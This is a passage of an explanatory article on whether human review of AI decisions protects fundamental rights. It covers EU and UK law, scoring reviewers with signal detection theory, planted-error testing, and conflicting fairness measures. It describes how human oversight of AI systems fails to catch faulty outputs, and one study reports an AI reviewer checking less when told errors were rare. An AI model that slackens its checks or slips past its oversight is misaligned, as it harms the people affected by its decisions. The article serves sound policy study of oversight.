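# Does human review of AI decisions protect people's rights? How the claim can be tested

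## What human review is meant to achieve and what would prove it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means assigning people to monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce the risks of its use. Often there is a human in the loop, a person who takes part in each decision before it takes effect. Lawmakers in the EU, the UK and elsewhere rely on such people to protect fundamental rights. In EU law these are the rights in the Charter of Fundamental Rights, including non-discrimination, privacy, social security and an effective remedy.

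Suppose a woman applies for housing support. An AI system at the benefits agency compares her file with past claims and recommends a refusal. A caseworker opens the file, reads the recommendation and confirms it, and the agency sends her a refusal letter. If the refusal is wrong, the woman loses money that the law entitles her to. The agency may also be discriminating if the system makes that mistake more often with foreign-born claimants than with others. The caseworker is the reviewer, the person who checks the AI output and may accept, change or reject it. If asked how it guards against either harm, the agency would point to that check.

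### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of them by use, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. Annex I covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

Article 14 contains the rule on oversight. In the European Commission's *Article 14*, a text consolidated to 27 July 2026, paragraph 1 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. Paragraph 2 states the purpose, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular those that remain after the Act's other requirements have done their work. Paragraph 4 turns to the reviewers. The provider, meaning the body that develops the system or has it developed and markets it, must supply it in such a way that they can:

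- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it misbehaves
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret that output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe halt.

All this applies "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 26(2) places a second duty on the deployer, the body that uses the system (in the example, the benefits agency). It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe this as a split in which the provider is responsible for design and the deployer for organisation.

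None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, according to an annotated online edition of *Article 14*. Until then, evidence about whether legally required review works has to come from older rules, laboratory studies and other countries.

The most important of the older rules is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Baum and Laux (2026) note in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that lawyers widely read the article as requiring a person inside the decision process,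 and they argue that Article 14 of the AI Act requires something structurally different. It is for the courts to decide how much a person must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated, and later case law addresses this question.

The UK inherited Article 22 but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive regime built on safeguards. The new Articles 22A to 22D have applied since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Article 22C gives a person facing a significant decision of that kind the right to receive information about it, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Huq (2026) points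 out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that these rights do not extend to decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where the AI materially influenced the result.

If the caseworker's click counts as meaningful involvement, the claimant can no longer use the Article 22C safeguards, although she can still bring an ordinary appeal. If the click also did nothing to catch a mistake, she lost one protection without gaining another. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a legal report for London's local authorities, identifies two functions of human review in UK data protection law: it helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and it is a compliance task in itself. An organisation can use review for both purposes without finding out whether its reviewers catch any mistakes.

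What makes involvement meaningful is therefore a question with consequences, and the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, has proposed an answer. According to the draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a human should:

- assess and review the decision at a point where this has an actual impact on the outcome
- have the ability to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
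- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The list is not exhaustive. The reviewer should check every decision about a person, not just occasional samples, and must act before the decision takes effect. The organisation should also record how the human was involved. In one of the ICO's examples, a system uses a claimant's profile to assess whether they are entitled to a social security benefit and how much they should get. The ICO treats this as solely automated. In another, a clocking-in system flags an employee's repeated lateness, but a personnel manager reviews the data and decides on the warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful human involvement.

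These criteria are still a draft. The ICO (2026) consulted on them from 31 March to 29 May, and its guidance timetable (*Technology*) scheduled the final version for winter 2026. On 13 November, the ICO's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

### Presence, ability and effect

People who say that a human reviews the AI's decisions may mean that a reviewer is present, that the reviewer can intervene, or that the review reduces harm to people's rights. These claims need different proof, and the first two can be true while the third is false.

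Presence is the easiest to establish, because a log entry with a name and time is usually enough. But "present" covers two different arrangements, which Baum and Laux compare to a gate and a switch. With a gate, the refusal letter cannot go out until the caseworker approves it, whereas with a switch it goes out unless the caseworker stops it in time. A compulsory sign-off is a gate even when it has become routine, so on their account a caseworker who approves 300 refusals in an afternoon without reading them is still a necessary part of the process.

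Ability also requires time, information, training, and an employer who tolerates disagreement. Baum and Laux argue that being in the right causal position is typically necessary but not sufficient for effective oversight. They also describe a reviewer who has the power to step in, watches closely, and rightly leaves everything alone. That vigilance has value because the reviewer would have stopped a faulty output had one appeared. But ability is hard to judge from records, because the agency's files would look the same if the reviewer had never read anything.

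Effect is what claimants care about, and it takes a comparison to show it. Validation, in the sense used here, means showing with evidence that review produces the effect the rule requires, and not only that a review took place. That comes down to comparing outcomes with review and outcomes without it, all else equal. For a single claimant *i*, let *H<sub>i</sub>*(1) be the harm she suffers if the AI output passes through a reviewer, and *H<sub>i</sub>*(0) the harm if the same output takes effect directly. The effect of review is the average, over all claimants, of

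*H<sub>i</sub>*(0) − *H<sub>i</sub>*(1).

A positive number means that review reduced harm, zero means that it made no difference overall, and a negative number means that it increased harm. Each claimant's case is either reviewed or not, so nobody observes what would have happened to the woman in the example without the caseworker. Researchers have to estimate it, for instance by randomly choosing which outputs go to a reviewer, or by having reviewers decide stored cases whose unreviewed outputs are already known.

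Error rates from a fraud scandal in Michigan suggest that human review reduces mistakes, but they fall well short of proving it. The state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to flag people for benefit fraud. The system sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not check and, if no answer came, began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that 93% of the fully automated fraud findings turned out to be wrong, compared with 44% of those in which a human reviewer took part. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud determination.

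Reviewers may have halved the error rate, but we can't tell from these figures because nobody randomly assigned cases to the two routes. If the cases that reached a person were different to begin with, perhaps with better evidence, the rates would have differed even if the reviewers contributed nothing. The figures also cover only accusations, so they don't show whether reviewers let real fraud through. Even if review did reduce errors, a process that wrongly accuses people in 44% of its findings is hard to call a safeguard.

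The ICO's criteria test the first two of the three claims. Most of them concern the reviewer's powers, training and timing, and the last concerns what the reviewer looks at. Only the phrase "actual impact on the outcome" comes close to describing the effect of review, and there it means that the review can change results. A caseworker who overturned sound approvals and confirmed wrongful refusals would have such an impact. An agency could therefore satisfy all five criteria in every case without reducing wrongful refusals. The criteria exist to sort decisions into two legal categories, so an agency that meets them has not yet shown anything about whether review protects people. The sorting is also uneven in practice. In the draft impact assessment for its guidance, the ICO (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

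Article 14 is more ambitious, because its second paragraph makes reducing risks to fundamental rights the aim of oversight. But its fourth paragraph, which sets out providers' duties, lists what they must enable reviewers to do. This approach is based on the assumption that those abilities reduce the risks, and Article 14 itself prescribes no test of whether they do.

### What a reviewer might be for

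What counts as "harm" in the formula above depends on why the reviewer is there. Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers rarely say. If nobody knows what the human should do, they argue, nobody can assess whether adding one has improved anything. They list nine roles, several of which one person may fill at once. Some have little to do with the quality of decisions. A reviewer may be there to slow a process down, to preserve a job, or to show that something has been done, and they suspect that many reviewers today serve mainly that last purpose. Four other goals matter most for rights, and each requires different evidence.

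**Correcting errors.** The reviewer is meant to reduce the number of wrong decisions, which can be tested by counting them with and without review. This requires ground truth, an agreed right answer for each case. Crootof and colleagues distinguish factual mistakes from outputs that are sensible in general but wrong for a particular person. For example, a medical system may reasonably assume that a blood transfusion is available if needed, but that assumption is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. An evaluator who scores reviewers only against the data the system already holds will miss this second kind of correction, or even count it as a mistake.

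**Protecting rights.** Human review can reduce the total number of errors and still make outcomes less equal between groups. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 100 people, 50 from each of two equally large groups of eligible claimants, and reviewers reverse 45 of the refusals in the first group and 15 in the second. Wrongful refusals fall from 100 to 40, but 5 of those remaining are in the first group and 35 in the second, a gap that did not exist before review. Evidence on non-discrimination therefore has to break results down by group. It also has to cover outputs that are statistically accurate but reflect a bias that society rejects, which Crootof and colleagues treat as a separate target for correction. Comparing these outputs with the "right" answers in past records cannot reliably reveal the bias, because the records may share it.

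**Respecting dignity.** Some Europeans regard a human decision-maker as a right in itself, because they believe a machine's verdict treats a person as an object. In the strong form of this view, a human's presence is enough to show respect, so it would be the only proof required, and no figures on wrongful refusals could count against it. Crootof and colleagues find a weaker form more palatable, in which the human makes the decision less objectifying by doing something, such as considering individual circumstances or giving the person a chance to contest the result. This form can be tested by checking whether the claimant got to tell her side and whether the reasons she received responded to it. Surveys of whether people feel respected are a poorer guide. Crootof and colleagues cite an empirical study in which legal decisions seemed less legitimate to people the more AI was involved, and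 they note that a human might make a decision *appear* more legitimate whether or not the justification is accurate.

**Carrying responsibility.** A named official gives the public someone to hold to account. Crootof and colleagues think this may be legitimate if the person has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Otherwise the reviewer absorbs blame that belongs to others. In one of their examples, the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel in 2017 and ten sailors died. The ship's new navigation system had let steering control pass between stations without the helmsmen realising it, and the on-screen notice was too small to help. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that such arrangements often fail for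 reasons outside the human's control, and urges lawmakers to assign responsibility accordingly instead of finding scapegoats. The relevant evidence for this goal is in staffing levels, interface designs and disciplinary files, since outcome statistics provide little evidence about it.

These goals can also conflict. A regulator might knowingly accept a less accurate process to keep a human decision-maker, and Crootof and colleagues allow for that choice. An agency that makes that choice should not then justify human review as a check on errors.

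### The objection that people cannot do the job

Ben Green, a US scholar of government algorithms, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argued that the evidence suggests people cannot provide the oversight these policies call for.

The argument centres on two habits, automation bias and algorithm aversion. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Psychologists knew it from aviation long before today's AI. In the benefits office, it leads a caseworker to confirm a wrongful refusal. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when following it would give better results, as when the caseworker throws out a sound recommendation. Reviewers can show both, on different days or with different kinds of claimant, and an agency that trains its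 staff to distrust the system may replace one with the other. The AI Act names only automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier found no explanation for that choice in the legislative history, and they believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly.

Green's second complaint is that oversight rules may lead agencies to buy faulty systems they would otherwise have refused, because officials believe a reviewer will catch the mistakes. The vendor and the agency can then both blame the reviewer when the system goes wrong. A comparison of reviewed and unreviewed decisions would miss this effect because it takes the system as given. Even if review reduced harm in every case, the rule could increase harm overall by leading agencies to adopt systems they should have rejected. Green would therefore require agencies to justify using an algorithm, and to show empirical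 support for any human oversight they propose, before a democratic public review decides whether they may go ahead.

Defenders of the AI Act can fairly reply that Article 14 requires effective oversight, so a powerless or inattentive reviewer does not satisfy it. Baum and Laux likewise interpret statutory oversight as requiring genuine preparedness and the capacity to intervene effectively. On that reading, evidence that typical reviewers fail suggests that typical arrangements would break the law, but it does not discredit the rule itself.

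The reply answers the charge that Article 14 requires only that a person be present. It is less effective against Green's main point, because setting a demanding standard does not make reviewers able to meet it. If reviewers of a certain kind of system cannot catch its errors under any realistic conditions, then either that system is unlawful or "effective" will come to mean something weaker in practice. Which of these happens depends on whether anyone checks that reviewers can catch the errors. The two sides are closer on this than they seem, because regulators who took "effective" literally would require roughly the empirical support that Green demands.

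The duty on automation bias leaves much room for the weaker meaning. The provider must enable reviewers "to remain aware" of the bias, but a reviewer can be aware of it and still not resist it. Laux and Ruschemeier add that the duty is awkward because it falls on the provider, while the bias arises in the deployer's offices, under the deployer's workloads and routines. They also expect it to be very difficult to prove that the bias occurred. If a caseworker confirms 98 of 100 recommended refusals, the caseworker may be relying too much on the system, or the system may have been right 98 times. To tell these apart, someone has to know which refusals were wrong, and for many decisions about people's rights that is hard or even impossible to establish.

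## How to score a reviewer's decisions

If someone knows which outputs were wrong, signal detection theory offers a standard way to score the reviewer. Psychologists developed it to study how people decide whether they have heard a faint tone in noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it to oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. They argue that effective oversight depends on people reliably detecting errors, which include unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. The theory gives separate measures of how well a reviewer can tell faulty outputs from sound ones and how readily the reviewer objects to outputs of either kind.

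### Hits and false alarms

A reviewer scores a hit by rejecting a faulty output, a miss by accepting one, and a false alarm by rejecting a sound one. The hit rate is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer rejects.

Suppose the benefits agency's system produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them faulty, and two reviewers each check all 1,000. Reviewer A overrides 60 faulty outputs and 40 sound ones. Reviewer B overrides 10 faulty outputs and 90 sound ones.

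| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Hit rate | 60 of 100 = 60% | 10 of 100 = 10% |
| False-alarm rate | 40 of 900 = 4.4% | 90 of 900 = 10% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | about 1.95 | 0 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 80 | 180 |

A and B look the same in the agency's log, which shows 100 overrides for each. But B rejects faulty and sound outputs at the same rate, as if picking files at random. If each justified override corrects a mistake and each unjustified one creates one, A cuts the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 80, while B raises it to 180. If every wrong decision counts as one unit of harm, the effect of review defined earlier, *H*(0) − *H*(1), averages +0.02 per case for A and −0.08 for B.

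An override rate of 1%, 10% or 40% therefore proves nothing on its own. But it is the figure an agency is most likely to have, and real rates appear in case records and inspections. In *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, the UK regulator ICO expects organisations to log each override of an AI decision and the reason for it. Such a log leaves out the faulty outputs that the reviewer accepted, so nobody can calculate a hit rate from it alone.

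Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", combines the two rates in one number:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve with that proportion of the area to its left. So z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is about 0.25 and z(4.4%) is about −1.70, which makes A's d′ 0.25 + 1.70 = 1.95. In the model behind the formula, every output gives the reviewer some impression that something is wrong, stronger for some outputs than for others. The impressions from sound outputs form one bell curve. Those from faulty outputs form a second curve of the same shape, shifted toward stronger impressions, and d′ is the distance between the two in standard deviations. The reviewer overrides whenever the impression passes a threshold.

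*EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in some of an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and had experts check the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. An error counted as caught if the expert gave the AI's rating a low agreement score. The experts seldom changed their own ratings afterwards, so the d′ measures how well they noticed errors, not how well they stopped them.

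Studies can define a hit differently, so comparing them requires checking each definition. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct AI advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm. A reviewer who accepts everything would have a hit rate of 100% under that definition and 0% under the one used here. Switching between the definitions leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of the response bias measure.

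### The threshold for overriding

Response bias describes where the reviewer places the threshold. The usual measure is the criterion, c:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

When the criterion is zero, the reviewer is as likely to miss a faulty output as to reject a sound one. A positive criterion means that the reviewer is reluctant to override. A's criterion is about 0.72 and B's is about 1.28, so both are reluctant, but only A shows any ability to tell faulty outputs from sound ones. Automation bias can show up as a criterion that is too high, and algorithm aversion as one that is too low. A caseworker who has stopped reading the files also loses sensitivity.

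Evaluators who count only hits will badly misjudge reviewers. A caseworker who rejected 60% of all outputs at random would match A's hit rate while also rejecting 540 sound decisions. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), who are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI, warn that a test that counts only hits "rewards suspicion". In their own test, they place true but surprising statements beside the errors so that over-suspicious candidates lose credit too.

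How high should the threshold be? That depends on how common faults are and on what is at stake. In the formula that Peh and colleagues give, a reviewer should override once the evidence is β\* times as likely to come from a faulty output as from a sound one, where

β\* = (sound outputs ÷ faulty outputs) × (stakes of a sound output ÷ stakes of a faulty output).

The stakes for each kind of output are the value of handling it correctly plus the harm of mishandling it. The example has nine sound outputs for every faulty one, so with equal stakes β\* is 9. A's threshold corresponds to a ratio of about 4, which would be right if a faulty output carried a little over twice the stakes of a sound one. Whether a wrongful refusal is twice as bad as a wrongful payment is a policy question, which the agency has to answer before it can say that A is too hesitant or too quick.

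The formula also shows how a skilled reviewer can make an accurate system worse. Suppose the agency improves its system until only 1% of outputs are faulty, and A keeps the same skill and threshold. Out of 1,000 outputs, A now catches 6 of the 10 faulty ones and wrongly rejects 44 of the 990 sound ones. A's review therefore raises the number of wrong decisions from 10 to 48. A could avoid this by raising the threshold, but would then catch fewer of the faulty outputs.

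The design of the software can also move the threshold, and accuracy figures may not show this. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. One group worked alone, three saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, and one had only tools for exploring the evidence. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or sensitivity (d′). But all three groups that saw recommendations needed less evidence to say the theme was present, with criteria 0.19 to 0.34 lower than those of people working alone. The group with only exploration tools did not differ significantly from people working alone. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion shifted just as much.

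These were word puzzles, and each person made only 20 judgements, ten of them as training, so the size of the shift may not be the same in casework. If something similar happened in a fraud unit, the total number of errors could stay level while more of them became false accusations. That would matter a good deal for rights, which is a reason to report hits and false alarms separately, as well as d′.

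### Rare faults and planted ones

Scoring a reviewer gets harder as the AI system gets better, because there are fewer faults to catch. If 1% of outputs are faulty, 1,000 real cases contain about 10 faults. A reviewer who catches 7 of them has an observed hit rate of 70%, but the 95% confidence interval, by an exact binomial method, runs from roughly 35% to 93%. The reviewer could therefore be someone who misses nearly two faults in three or someone who misses hardly any. Even a perfect score on 10 faults is compatible with a true miss rate of about 26%. Peh and colleagues do the same calculation for a different purpose. On their figures, a reviewer would have to catch 29 faults without a miss to show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 10%.

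The formula also fails for a perfect score, because z(100%) is infinite. The common fix is to add a half to the number of hits and one to the number of faults, so 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%. False alarms get the same adjustment.

All this assumes that someone knows there were 10 faults. In live work, finding that out means rechecking the files the reviewer accepted, which are most of the files.

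Testers can solve this by planting known faults in the reviewer's queue. They know the right answers because they made the faults, and they can plant as many as the statistics require. If the reviewer catches 70 of 100 planted faults, the confidence interval for the catch rate narrows to between 60% and 79%. If faults occur naturally in 1% of cases, finding 100 of them would take about 10,000 cases. The ICO suggests that organisations consider a similar method, "mystery shopping" exercises with deliberately misleading information, to make sure that reviewers' input is meaningful.

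Planting errors that test a reviewer well is hard. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes an attempt to test AI reviewers by inserting 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The first set was so basic that the AI models caught nearly all of them. Making harder errors required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes, for instance removing the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure. For a benefits agency, the equivalent might be a refusal that looks complete but rests on a file missing one medical letter.

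A reviewer's hit rate depends largely on which errors the tester plants. In *EduPanel*, the experts caught 29% of the planted errors that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. An agency could therefore raise its reviewers' hit rate simply by planting bigger errors. A published hit rate means little without a description of the planted errors and some evidence that they resemble the system's real ones.

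Reviewers may behave differently in a test if faults are more common there than in real work. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research in which human inspectors disproportionately missed rare targets, and argues that verifying highly accurate output can therefore take more effort as accuracy improves. Expectations alone may change how hard a reviewer looks. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked financial briefs in which the true error rate was 30%. When the experimenters told it that the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief, where nine would have covered every line. The paper notes that this is not direct evidence about people. But both findings suggest that a reviewer who meets a fault in every tenth file during a test will probably look harder than one who meets a fault in every hundredth file at work, so the test is likely to overstate how well the reviewer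 normally does.

The obvious answer is to plant faults sparsely and without warning, but at one per hundred files, a reviewer must again check 10,000 files to encounter 100 planted faults. An agency can reach that number sooner by pooling results from many caseworkers, but it then learns the hit rate of the office, not of any one person. It must also remove the planted files before any letters go to claimants, and pay staff for the time they spend on invented cases.

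Reviewers can feel confident and still miss errors, so asking how confident they feel is no substitute for checking their decisions, though it would be much easier. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced faulty work with no visible sign of failure. Participants were often highly confident when they missed these defects. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the problem, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

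### Disparities between groups

Planted faults work for mistakes that are visible in a single file, but discrimination often isn't visible there. Suppose the system approves 50% of claims from people born in the country and 40% of equally strong claims from people born abroad. Each refusal comes with a reason that may look defensible, such as a missing payslip or a gap in the address history. A caseworker who opens one of these files can't see from it how often the other group is approved. In terms of the theory, the two bell curves overlap completely, and sensitivity to the disparity is zero no matter how careful the caseworker is.

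Even someone who keeps a tally needs many files to detect a gap between two groups. If their success rates are 50% and 40%, an analyst needs nearly 400 files from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a five-point gap, the analyst needs nearly 1,600 per group. With only 20 files from each group, perhaps a few days' work, the disadvantaged group would do at least as well as the other about three times in ten by chance, even if the true gap were ten points. An analyst who finds a significant gap still has to check whether the claims were comparable and whether the law allows the difference.

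A tally of decisions is much more reliable than memory. *On Bias in Detecting Bias* (Jakob, Shechter and colleagues, 2026) used signal detection to measure how well people spot gender discrimination in pay decisions. The decisions came from a fictional panel of supervisors, not an AI system, but the task was much like a reviewer's. Participants saw 256 cases one at a time, each with a name, a portrait, three performance scores and the panel's decision. They knew there had been complaints about bias, and they flagged decisions that seemed to deserve further scrutiny. They did reasonably well on single cases, with an average d′ of about 1.7. With no bias towards or against flagging, that corresponds to catching about 80% of the unjust decisions and wrongly flagging about 20% of the just ones.

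Participants judged the overall pattern much less reliably. In one version, the panel gave raises to 75% of the men and 25% of the women, although equal numbers deserved one. Participants rated the panel's bias at 3.01 on average, on a scale from 0 to 4 where 2 meant no systematic bias and higher numbers meant bias against women. When the panel instead gave raises to 75% of the women and 25% of the men, the average was 1.62. The disparity was equally large, but ratings moved only about a third as far from the midpoint when it ran against the stereotype. In a version with no gender bias, participants still reported a slight bias against women.

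These people had been warned to look for bias, and they saw the full 50-point gap. A caseworker who sees a fraction of the files, with a ten-point gap and no warning, is much less likely to notice. *Social bias blind spots* (Jaeger, Paolacci and Boegershausen, 2025) studied outcomes that favoured attractive people and found that participants seemed to tolerate them partly because they didn't notice the bias.

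Jakob and colleagues also found that the threshold depended on the kind of case. Participants were more likely to flag denied raises than granted ones, whether or not the decision was unjust. To a smaller degree, they were more likely to flag a denial when the employee was a woman and a granted raise when the employee was a man. If caseworkers show a similar pattern, they will protect some groups better than others even if their sensitivity is the same for everyone. An evaluation should therefore calculate hit and false-alarm rates for each group, which multiplies the number of planted files it needs.

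The ICO wants a person to check every decision, so its draft guidance focuses reviewers on single cases. That may be sensible for catching individual mistakes, but it won't reveal a disparity between groups. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) splits oversight into layers for this reason. In the real-time layer, people check and correct single outputs. In the systemic layer, developers or analysts monitor the system over many cases and can have it retrained or redesigned. A compliance layer enforces legal and contractual duties. The paper places group fairness in the longer-term work on aggregate data. Caseworkers don't have that data, so an agency can't rely on them alone to prevent discrimination.

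Software can restore some of that wider view to the caseworker. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) proposes a monitor that alerts the reviewer to look more closely when an individual output may be unfair. A tester who knows which outputs are unfair could use planted cases to check whether such alerts raise d′.

### When there is no right answer to score against

For inaccurate outputs, that condition is often met eventually. For example, once a missing payslip arrives or a tribunal establishes what the claimant earned, the evaluator can mark the original output as right or wrong. (Sometimes the outcome is visible only for people who received one of the possible decisions, which creates a separate problem.) For unfair outputs, waiting doesn't help because no later event settles what would have been fair. Langer, Baum and Schlicker accept this in their signal detection account,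 which requires someone to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count hits and misses.

Jakob and colleagues could calculate d′ because they had made that choice themselves, by defining an employee as deserving a raise if the average of the three scores was above 3.5. Participants practised until they had predicted 18 out of 20 consecutive decisions correctly before they began looking for bias. Few agencies have such a clear rule, and those that did might not need a reviewer to apply it.

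Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare checklists with empirical tests of whether reviewers detect and override bad outputs, and suggest combining the two. They point out that both approaches lack a clear ground truth for fairness. Fairness has several definitions that cannot all be satisfied at once. They ask whether a fairness monitor that detects only one type of violation has truly succeeded. The same doubt applies to a reviewer who scores well on one type of planted unfairness.

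The system refuses some claims because of gaps in address history. It applies this rule to everyone, but people who have moved between countries are more likely to have such gaps. A caseworker overrides 60 of these refusals because the rule seems to penalise foreign-born claimants for no good reason. The 60 overrides count as false alarms if fairness means applying the same rule to everyone, but as hits if it means not putting a group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification.

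## Rival measures of discrimination and the legal test

The two ways of scoring those 60 overrides reflect a wider disagreement. Computer scientists have proposed many fairness measures, which are statistics, such as the gap in selection rates, that compare how a system treats different groups. EU discrimination law has its own test, which isn't equivalent to any of them.

### Five measures for one system

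Suppose the benefits agency also uses an AI system to select claimants for investigation. An investigation burdens even people who have done nothing wrong, because it involves interviews, demands for documents and perhaps a suspended payment. The system covers 3,000 foreign-born and 3,000 native-born claimants. In this invented example, 40% of the foreign-born claimants and 20% of the native-born ones have an irregularity in their payments, which may be fraud or an honest mistake on a confusing form. The table applies four common measures to the system's selections.

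| Measure | What must be equal | Foreign-born | Native-born |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | Share of all claimants whom the system selects | 1,400 of 3,000 = 46.7% | 700 of 3,000 = 23.3% |
| Equal false positive rates | Share of claimants with nothing wrong whom the system selects | 560 of 1,800 = 31.1% | 280 of 2,400 = 11.7% |
| Equal miss rates | Share of claimants with an irregularity whom the system passes over | 360 of 1,200 = 30% | 180 of 600 = 30% |
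| Equal precision | Share of selected claimants who have an irregularity | 840 of 1,400 = 60% | 420 of 700 = 60% |

(The misses here are the system's failures to spot irregularities, not a reviewer's failures to spot the system's faults.)

The system passes on miss rates and precision but fails on selection rates and false positive rates. Among claimants with nothing wrong in their claims, a foreign-born person is more than two and a half times as likely to be investigated as a native-born person. Researchers also call equal selection rates "demographic parity" and equal precision "predictive parity". "Equalised odds" means that false positive rates and miss rates are both equal.

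A fifth approach is for the agency to withhold protected characteristics from the system. These are traits, such as sex or ethnic origin, on which the law forbids discrimination. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, warn that this "fairness through unawareness" can be misleading. For example, a recruitment tool that Amazon was developing in 2017 did not use gender directly, but it marked down applicants who had played in a women's chess team or attended a women's college (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023, *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*). Amazon said it never used the tool. The team and the college were proxies, features that stand in for a characteristic the system doesn't have. Gaps in address history could similarly be a proxy for foreign birth.

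Each measure rests on a view about what can justify a difference between groups. Weerts and colleagues explain that people who demand equal selection rates do not accept recorded outcomes as a justification, either because the records are unreliable or because they reflect an injustice that should not be repeated. Under equalised odds, the records can justify treating groups differently. That is a large concession in the benefits example, because an agency finds irregularities only where it looks. If investigators have checked foreign-born claimants more closely for years, the agency's records may overstate the difference between the groups.

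### Why the measures conflict

An engineer might hope to fix the system until it passes every test. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed with one equation why this usually can't work:

*FPR* = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *PPV*) ÷ *PPV*] × (1 − *FNR*).

*FPR* is the false positive rate, and *FNR* is the false negative rate, or miss rate. *PPV* is the positive predictive value, or precision, and *p* is the true share of the group with an irregularity.

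The equation follows from counting. In a group of *N* claimants, *pN* have an irregularity, and the system correctly selects *pN*(1 − *FNR*) of them. For every correct selection it makes (1 − *PPV*) ÷ *PPV* wrong ones, which at a precision of 60% is two wrong selections for every three correct ones. Multiplying the number of correct selections by this ratio gives the number of people wrongly selected. Dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* claimants who have no irregularity gives the false positive rate.

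With a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.3 in both groups, the results are:

- foreign-born: (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × 0.7 = 31.1%
- native-born: (0.2 ÷ 0.8) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × 0.7 = 11.7%.

Only *p* differs between the two lines, so the gap in false positives can arise without prejudice in the code. It disappears if both groups have the same irregularity rate, or if the system never selects anyone wrongly. Otherwise the engineer can remove it only by creating an inequality in another measure. Suppose a better model cuts the foreign-born false positive rate to 11.7% and still misses 30% of irregularities. Precision is then 80% for foreign-born claimants and 60% for native-born ones. Native-born claimants could complain that the agency investigates them on weaker evidence.

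Chouldechova was responding to a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the tool was equally precise for both groups. Both were right. In the Florida data on 6,150 defendants, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with equal precision had to have unequal error rates. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan reached a similar result for risk scores. In general, if a score has the same meaning for both groups, the average scores of reoffenders and of non-reoffenders cannot both be equal across the groups.

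### What a reviewer would change

Suppose a caseworker receives the 2,100 selected files with an instruction to "prevent discrimination". The caseworker can clear claimants but can't tell from the files which ones are innocent, so clearing foreign-born claimants removes equal shares of the innocent and the rest.

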